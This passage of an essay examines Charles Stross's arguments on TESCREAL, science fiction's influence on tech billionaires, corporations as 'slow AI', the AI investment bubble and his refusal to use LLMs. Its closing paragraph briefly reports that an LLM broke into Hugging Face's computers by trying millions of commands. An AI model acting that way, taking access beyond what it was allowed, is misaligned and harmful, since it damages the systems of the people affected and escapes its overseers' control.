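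This is unfair to effective altruism, much of whose money buys malaria nets and other help for poor people alive now. It is fairer to the strongest forms of longtermism, in which the number of possible future people can outweigh every other concern. The remark about destiny is weaker. Longtermists spend so much time on human extinction because they think nothing guarantees that humanity will have a future, so it is odd to say they believe in a destiny.

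Stross also traced how the ideas reached the billionaires. Scientific American published a shorter version of the talk, *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*, by late December 2023. It starts with Hugo Gernsback, who launched the magazine *Amazing Stories* in 1926 and, in Stross's view, mixed faith in technology with American capitalism and the romance of the frontier. John W. Campbell, a racist, edited the rival *Astounding* from 1937 to 1971 and published Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov. The ideas also drew laissez-faire economics from Ayn Rand and a quasi-religion from cosmism. Later authors recycled what they had read because readers wanted more of it. Stross compared the genre to a large language model trained on the output of earlier ones.

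Stross estimates that people who read these books as teenagers now have more than half a trillion dollars between them. Elon Musk wants to colonise Mars, Jeff Bezos prefers the giant orbital habitats proposed in the 1970s, and Peter Thiel has funded AI, life extension and floating cities. Stross called the result "essentially a theological program" and said it was meant to make its high priests rich.

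He thought it had also reached governments. The UK had just held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had interviewed Musk on stage at a related event. *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023) quotes Stross as saying that the summit's "whole panicky agenda" seemed to come from stories by popular entertainers like him.

### Do billionaires really get their plans from novels?

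Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026) reports that Musk told Pentagon leaders in January 2026, "We want to make Star Trek real". Mark Zuckerberg spent $10 billion on the Metaverse, an idea from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. By 2026 Stross's argument had entered academic work. Boucher and McAvan (2026) wrote that people generally agree that the problem is that billionaires misread dystopias as utopias.

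The economics blogger Noah Smith disagrees. He went through Stross's examples in *In defense of science fiction* and found hardly any Torment Nexuses. Writers usually present space settlement and longer lives as good, and Musk's favourites do too. *Star Trek* is a utopia, and so is the Culture, the socialist galactic civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, from which Musk took the names of his rocket barges. *Snow Crash* counts against Smith's argument because its future is grim, but one expensive example is not enough to show a pattern.

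Smith also noticed that Stross makes two conflicting arguments. In the Torment Nexus joke, billionaires misunderstand stories that authors meant as warnings. In Stross's history of the genre, they understand Gernsback and Campbell perfectly well and absorb the politics. Both could be true of different books, but Stross's case rests mostly on the second argument, which the joke doesn't support.

The second argument also depends on the books having changed their readers. Smith suspects that right-wing billionaires choose the fiction that suits them, since anyone who reads widely will meet Ursula K. Le Guin as well as Heinlein. In a HackerNoon column, *The Trouble with Blaming Sci-Fi for Silicon Valley's Obsessions*, tprstly (2025) similarly objected to the sweeping assumption that people able to build such companies had understood only the science fiction of the 1970s. The column also treats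 Stross's admission that he writes to earn a living as fatal to his argument, but the admission seems to strengthen it. If authors are guessing for money, billionaires have even more reason not to take their advice.

The novelist Lois McMaster Bujold made the sensible part of Stross's warning more calmly in Nautilus, where she said that fiction is useful for brainstorming but rewards drama over prudent problem solving. Fiction probably influences which projects billionaires choose, particularly ones like a Mars colony that are unlikely to make an early profit. It explains much less about why companies build AI, since they have ordinary commercial reasons to do so.

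### Is TESCREAL one movement?

The case for a single label is mostly historical. In a 2024 paper, AFP reported, Gebru and Torres described the seven ideologies as a "bundle" behind the race to build AI smarter than humans, and traced its roots to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. The ideologies also share members. Yudkowsky and Stross were both on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. Stross told AFP that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had "strip-mined" the list's conversations for his books.

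Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* accepts that the concept can help outsiders understand what is going on. But it objects that Torres assumes anyone who believes one part believes the rest, when an effective altruist may well worry about advanced AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Stross was more careful, calling the seven "separate but overlapping beliefs", though he then wrote about them as one ideology with one set of high priests.

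The TESCREAL label is least useful on the question that now matters most, whether to build superintelligence. Stross's list of billionaires includes the investor Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto calls for unregulated technology. Shullenberger (2026) notes in *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* that Yudkowsky has turned radically against AI. Applying the label to both men shows where some of their vocabulary came from but almost nothing about what they want.

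### If it is a religion, is it wrong?

Stross was blunter than before in an AFP interview twenty years after *Accelerando*, evidently in 2025. He said TESCREAL is what you get when bright "former Christians" interested in technology reinvent religion. Christianity had picked up ideas from many sources, he said, and these former Christians were doing the same with ideas about machines.

Many people who do not share Stross's politics now say something similar. Sammons (2026), in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, adopted the label for the Catholic magazine *Crisis* and called the movement "an ape of Catholicism". Shullenberger quoted the teenage Yudkowsky, who had described the pursuit of superintelligence as "the Interim Meaning of Life". That quotation is better evidence than anything about Fyodorov because it shows that the belief served as a religion for a particular person.

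The comparison with religion still does not show whether superintelligence is possible, and the LessWrong readers of 2011 were right about that. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training advanced models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction this decade above ten percent. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, compared these statements to older talk of raptures and doubted that the number had much support. That doubt is reasonable, but it concerns the evidence for the number and does not depend on any resemblance to religion.

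The comparison with religion is more useful as a warning about behaviour. People who expect paradise or extinction can justify almost any sacrifice in the meantime, especially by others. This danger does not depend on the beliefs being false, and people would have even more to fight about if somebody could build an AI heaven. Stross told AFP he was working on a story in which humanity's distant descendants fight holy wars over who will set the rules in such a heaven, which nobody has built.

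## Why does Stross compare corporations to AI, and why does he distrust large language models?

Stross describes corporations as very old, very slow AIs. He thinks these artificial agents have been running much of the world for centuries, and that people who fear a future superintelligence overlook them. He made this case in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk he gave in December 2017 at the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual gathering of hackers in Germany, and posted on the blog the following month. The abstract, which appeared in Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017), described the talk as a "rambling, discursive, and angry tour" of what had gone wrong with the 21st century, much of which Stross blamed on corporations.

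### Corporations as slow AI

Stross took his definition of a corporation from Stewart Kyd, who wrote the first English treatise on corporate law in the late eighteenth century. Kyd called it "a collection of many individuals united into one body". It has an artificial form, it outlives its members, and the law lets it act in several respects as an individual, with powers that depend on its design. Stross asked the audience whether that sounded like software.

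He dated the first AI of this kind to "no earlier than 1553 and no later than 1844". Until 1844, forming a company in Britain required a royal charter or an act of Parliament. The Joint Stock Companies Act of that year set up a register and let anyone who paid the fee create a company that was a legal person. Stross didn't explain the earlier date, but he was probably thinking of the English trading venture that became the Muscovy Company.

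Stross says corporations also behave like living things, in that they have goals, eat one another and die. A typical company in the S&P 500 index lasted 60 years in the 1950s and less than 20 by 2017. He compares employees to the cells of a body because a company can replace any of them with another person or, increasingly, with software. A company can even remove a chief executive who damages it, as had recently happened to the film producer Harvey Weinstein.

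Stross then turned to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can improve itself but can't change its goal, so it eventually turns all the metal in the solar system into paperclips, whatever this does to the people who built it. Stross thought Elon Musk, who feared such a machine, should look at his own companies, since Tesla maximises batteries and SpaceX maximises payloads in orbit. Every company's underlying goal is revenue, because a company that makes no money goes bankrupt or a bigger one takes it over.

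A company usually earns revenue by selling its product, but sometimes it changes its surroundings instead. Stross's main example was the car. Mass motoring needs oil, roads and insurance, and it does better where towns sprawl and the law keeps pedestrians out of the way, so car companies pay lobbyists to seek favourable laws. Stross said these industries together kill about 1.25 million people a year in road accidents, as a side effect of selling cars.

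Stross also used cars to show that regulation can work, crediting governments with making them much safer than they were in the 1930s. But regulators often come from the industries they oversee, because few other people understand the technology. The law is also slow. Uber was eight years old and had spread around the world by the time the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service.

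Companies are less like a paperclip maximiser than the comparison suggests. The imagined machine is frightening because it has one goal and nothing can divert it. Stross conceded that companies have several goals, including whatever the person in charge wants. They also have employees who can object or resign. People have long complained that companies pursue revenue at other people's expense, and the comparison mainly adds that nobody at the company has to intend the harm.

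The comparison works best for advertising, where the company and its software really do have the same narrow goal of holding people's attention. When the web opened to the public in the mid-1990s, companies assumed that charging people a fraction of a cent per page would cost too much to administer, so they sold advertisements. Attention is scarce, since a week has only 168 hours, and most advertisements reach people who don't want the product. Stross, for example, has a cat and will never buy dog biscuits. Advertisers therefore want to know as much as possible about each person, and platforms want to keep people looking. Threats and horrors hold people's attention as readily as pleasant things do, so a program that selects for attention will show them plenty of both.

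Stross expected the same methods to ruin elections. He cited Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used social media data to find persuadable voters in important districts, though he gave no evidence that it had changed many votes.

### Does the comparison make AI less frightening?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang published a similar argument slightly earlier, and members of the discussion site MetaFilter were debating it on 18 December 2017 in *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017). Chiang wrote that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". In his view, technology billionaires assume that an AI would stop at nothing because that is how they run their companies.

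The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, agreed that corporations resemble superintelligent machines, since both would pursue a goal and ignore everything else that people value. At Facebook, he wrote, everyone knows that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on it. Alexander objected to using the likeness as evidence that fears about AI are absurd. Stars resemble fusion power plants, he argued, but nobody concludes from this that fusion plants will never exist. He added that philosophers such as Nick Bostrom had raised the fears before Silicon Valley took an interest.

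Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point because Chiang was really writing about capitalism. One of them said Stross differed from Chiang because Stross used the history of corporations to predict how AI would develop and did not call fears of AI absurd. That is mostly fair, but Stross also called Musk's alarm "curiously mirror blind" and dismissed the singularity in the first few minutes of the talk. Listeners could easily have concluded that the danger from corporations made the danger from AI imaginary, and Alexander's objection applies to anyone who did.

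Another reader traced the idea to *Accelerando*, in which the hostile machine intelligences descend from trading systems. He had found the idea insightful until he realized how much motivated reasoning it takes to single out corporations. Kyd's definition fits a university or a chartered town equally well, and Alexander counted politics, which optimises for getting elected, as the same kind of process.

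Alexander did not make the most important reply, which is that a corporation can't be much faster or cleverer than the people in it. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* explains this using Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence, which are based on speed, numbers and quality of thought. Corporations come closest to the kind based on numbers, because they can divide a large job among thousands of people. But no number of people could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with general relativity.

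Adding employees is a poor substitute for talent. Suppose each employee suggests one idea, the quality of ideas is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the company always picks the best. The best idea averages about 131 with ten employees, about 150 with a hundred and about 165 with a thousand, so each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. Real companies probably do worse, because colleagues tend to think alike and managers can choose only the ideas they recognise as good.

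Speed also matters for control. Governments can sometimes keep up with companies because both depend on people who need time to read, meet and decide. Stross accepted this, saying that the law would cope even worse with "true AIs" that evolved too fast for it to follow. If his argument is right, people have more reason to worry about fast AI, whether or not a singularity is coming.

### Boeing without a mind

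Stross returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence: Threat or Menace?* (2019), a talk at the University of Edinburgh's *IT Futures* conference. He thought Boeing functioned as an AI system, though he did not think it had a mind "as such". A Boeing 787 has about six million parts. No engineer could design one alone, and Boeing's process for designing airliners doesn't rely on any one person. Stross compared the company to the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules.

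In 2017 Stross had worried mainly about companies that bend governments and the public to their needs, but in another passage of *Artificial Intelligence* he predicted opaque systems that would absorb society's unspoken prejudices and make decisions nobody could challenge. The threat was "not killer robots, but 'computer says no' without recourse to appeal". This claim is more modest and easier to defend because it doesn't require a runaway machine. It doesn't even require a profit motive, since a government office can refuse somebody a benefit in the same way.

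The Boeing example raises a problem for Stross's later writing on large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots and learn to predict and produce language from huge amounts of text. If a company can design an airliner without a mind, then we learn little about what an LLM can do by showing that it has no mind.

### The bubble

In his 2025 posts, Stross treats AI mostly as a financial swindle. On 7 April, in a post about Donald Trump's tariffs, he wrote that the generative AI bubble seemed to be collapsing. He expected an American dictatorship to use the spare data centres to identify protesters. On 23 September he wrote that the technology was not AI but "at best, deep learning", and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a clear path to profitability. He thought the boom served to prop up share prices, commercial property and demand for fossil fuels. On 17 October he compared AI data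 centres to Bored Ape NFTs, digital collectibles that had briefly sold for very high prices. He thought LLMs had limited uses, and he expected people to run them on their own hardware for those.

The April remark was wrong. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic raised about $81 billion on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, and that the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The NFT comparison also looks weaker now. Hardly anyone did anything with a Bored Ape except own or sell it, whereas a quarter of US businesses were using AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026.

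AI may still be a bubble. Investors can overpay for something useful, as they did for railways, and a record share sale could happen with or without a bubble. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December, so investors are unsure what the company is worth.

In December 2025, the technology writers Tim O'Reilly and Mike Loukides proposed better tests for a bubble, according to an article quoted in *August 2026 AI links* (2026). If AI is a bubble, we should expect AI companies to keep relying on circular financing, business projects to stall at the pilot stage, and investors eventually to demand profits that the companies can't deliver. McKinsey's August 2026 survey partly supports the second sign, because the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Three months later, the demand for profits had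 not stopped investors from buying Anthropic's shares. But selling shares does not make a company profitable, so Stross's doubts about profitability remain unresolved.

### Barnum's Law

"Barnum's Law of CEOs" (9 December 2025) contains Stross's most original argument about LLMs. He wanted to explain why executives were ordering staff to use tools that he believed slowed them down.

His explanation, which he called speculation, starts with the chief executive's job. In a well-run company, the people closest to the work make most of the decisions. When they disagree, the dispute moves up through management, and the chief executive settles whatever nobody else could. Much of the job is therefore listening to arguments. LLMs are very good at producing plausible arguments, so executives mistake them for intelligence. They then assume that the tools suit everyone else's work too, and that anyone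 who avoids them is lazy or a luddite. AI companies benefit from this mistake because chief executives make the biggest purchases.

Stross cited a study in which developers thought AI made them 20% faster when they had actually worked 19% slower. METR, the evaluation group, ran it in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The random assignment makes this better evidence than most, but the sample was small, and people who already know a project well probably have less to gain from help.

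The tools are also out of date. Simon Willison's *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) identifies three jumps in the abilities of LLMs and coding agents, and begins with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released fifteen days before Stross's post. When METR tried to repeat its study, the results were hard to interpret because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, but METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026. In November 2026 it reported that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding tasks. Stross's unqualified claim that LLMs reduce programmers' productivity was out of date within months, if it was ever true of programmers in general.

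METR's experiment also complicates the theory because the people who misjudged AI were programmers assessing its effect on their own work, whereas Stross thinks executives are especially easy to fool.

His other evidence was a survey of about 7,000 professionals in six countries, commissioned by the human resources software company Dayforce. It found that 87% of executives used AI at work, compared with 57% of managers and 27% of employees. Stross's theory could explain this gap, but so could the fact that executives spend much of their time on emails, summaries and presentations, which LLMs handle well, and rarely need permission to try a new tool. The gap may also have narrowed. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, though only 16% used it daily. The two surveys also asked different questions.

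The weakest part of the post is its description of what LLMs do. Stross wrote that an LLM does not answer a question but produces something resembling an answer, and called the technology "autocomplete on steroids". Mathematics is a good test of this claim, because a text that only resembles a proof will fail when checked. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the shortest routes between corners of many-dimensional shapes, and the disproof passed the proof-checking program Lean. An analysis on LessWrong the following month counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Even if an LLM has no more of a mind than Boeing, it can evidently prove theorems in the sense that Boeing can design airliners.

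### Why Stross won't use an LLM

In an earlier post, Stross refused to open a ChatGPT account. He expected hackers to steal the list of users eventually, and thought being on it could end a novelist's career. An admirer who used AI in his own writing found this stupid. He believed an alien intelligence had landed on Earth and that science fiction writers were ignoring it, even though they were unusually well suited to question and even guide it. He argued that if creative people stayed away, mathematicians would shape the technology without them.

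This reply is persuasive about curiosity but doesn't address the risk to a career, which has since become more obvious. In July 2026 the novelist John Scalzi wrote about a first novel that lost its chance at publication and a possible film adaptation after people suspected its author of using AI. Detection software often mistakes human writing for a machine's, and a new author has no earlier books to offer as evidence.

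Stross explained his position more fully in "On the non-use of AI in my writing process", posted at the start of August 2026. *The Register* covered his and Scalzi's objections on 3 August, according to Writeo's *Two Sci-Fi Authors Just Explained, in Plain Terms, Why They Won't Touch* (2026). His first reason is that he writes fiction because he enjoys the process, so he sees no point in handing it over. He also objects to how AI companies obtained their training data. Antipov's *Скальци и Джордж Мартин объявили войну Майкрософт и Гугл призывая бойкотировать умные* (2026) reported that Stross compared their business to stealing somebody's property and then trying to sell it back. He is among the authors covered by Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, though he was not a named plaintiff. Bots collecting text from his blog also periodically overload its old server.

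Stross would accept a model that ran on his own computer and worked like a spell-checker. It could list the scenes of a manuscript in order, or chart where each character appears. He would not give a plot outline to ChatGPT or Claude, in case the company trained its next model on it and that model reproduced the plot for somebody else. That could happen, but only if the company did train on the outline and the model retained text that probably appeared only once in its training data. The complaint about stolen books is stronger because companies have already done this.

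In the same post, Stross denied that LLMs are sentient. In the passage quoted in *August 2026 AI links*, he called them "word-association mechanisms" with no body and no way to connect words to things in the world. He thought people see minds in them because evolution favoured those who looked for intentions behind what they noticed. If there are lion droppings nearby and the gazelles have stopped coming to the watering hole, it is wise to assume there are lions. Joseph Weizenbaum saw something similar at MIT in the 1960s, when people credited his chatbot ELIZA with understanding, although it mostly turned their remarks into questions.

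ELIZA shows that people are bad at telling whether a machine has a mind, but not that later machines lack one, so Stross's case depends on his claim about bodies and words. That claim is weaker than it used to be, because many models now process images, and agents can act on a computer and see the results. Nobody has shown that these abilities are enough for sentience, or that sentience requires a body.

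It also matters less to safety than one might expect. The economist Brad DeLong, quoted in the same collection of links, agreed that LLMs are autocomplete on steroids and have no mind. He said this while explaining how an LLM had broken into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face by trying millions of commands until something worked.
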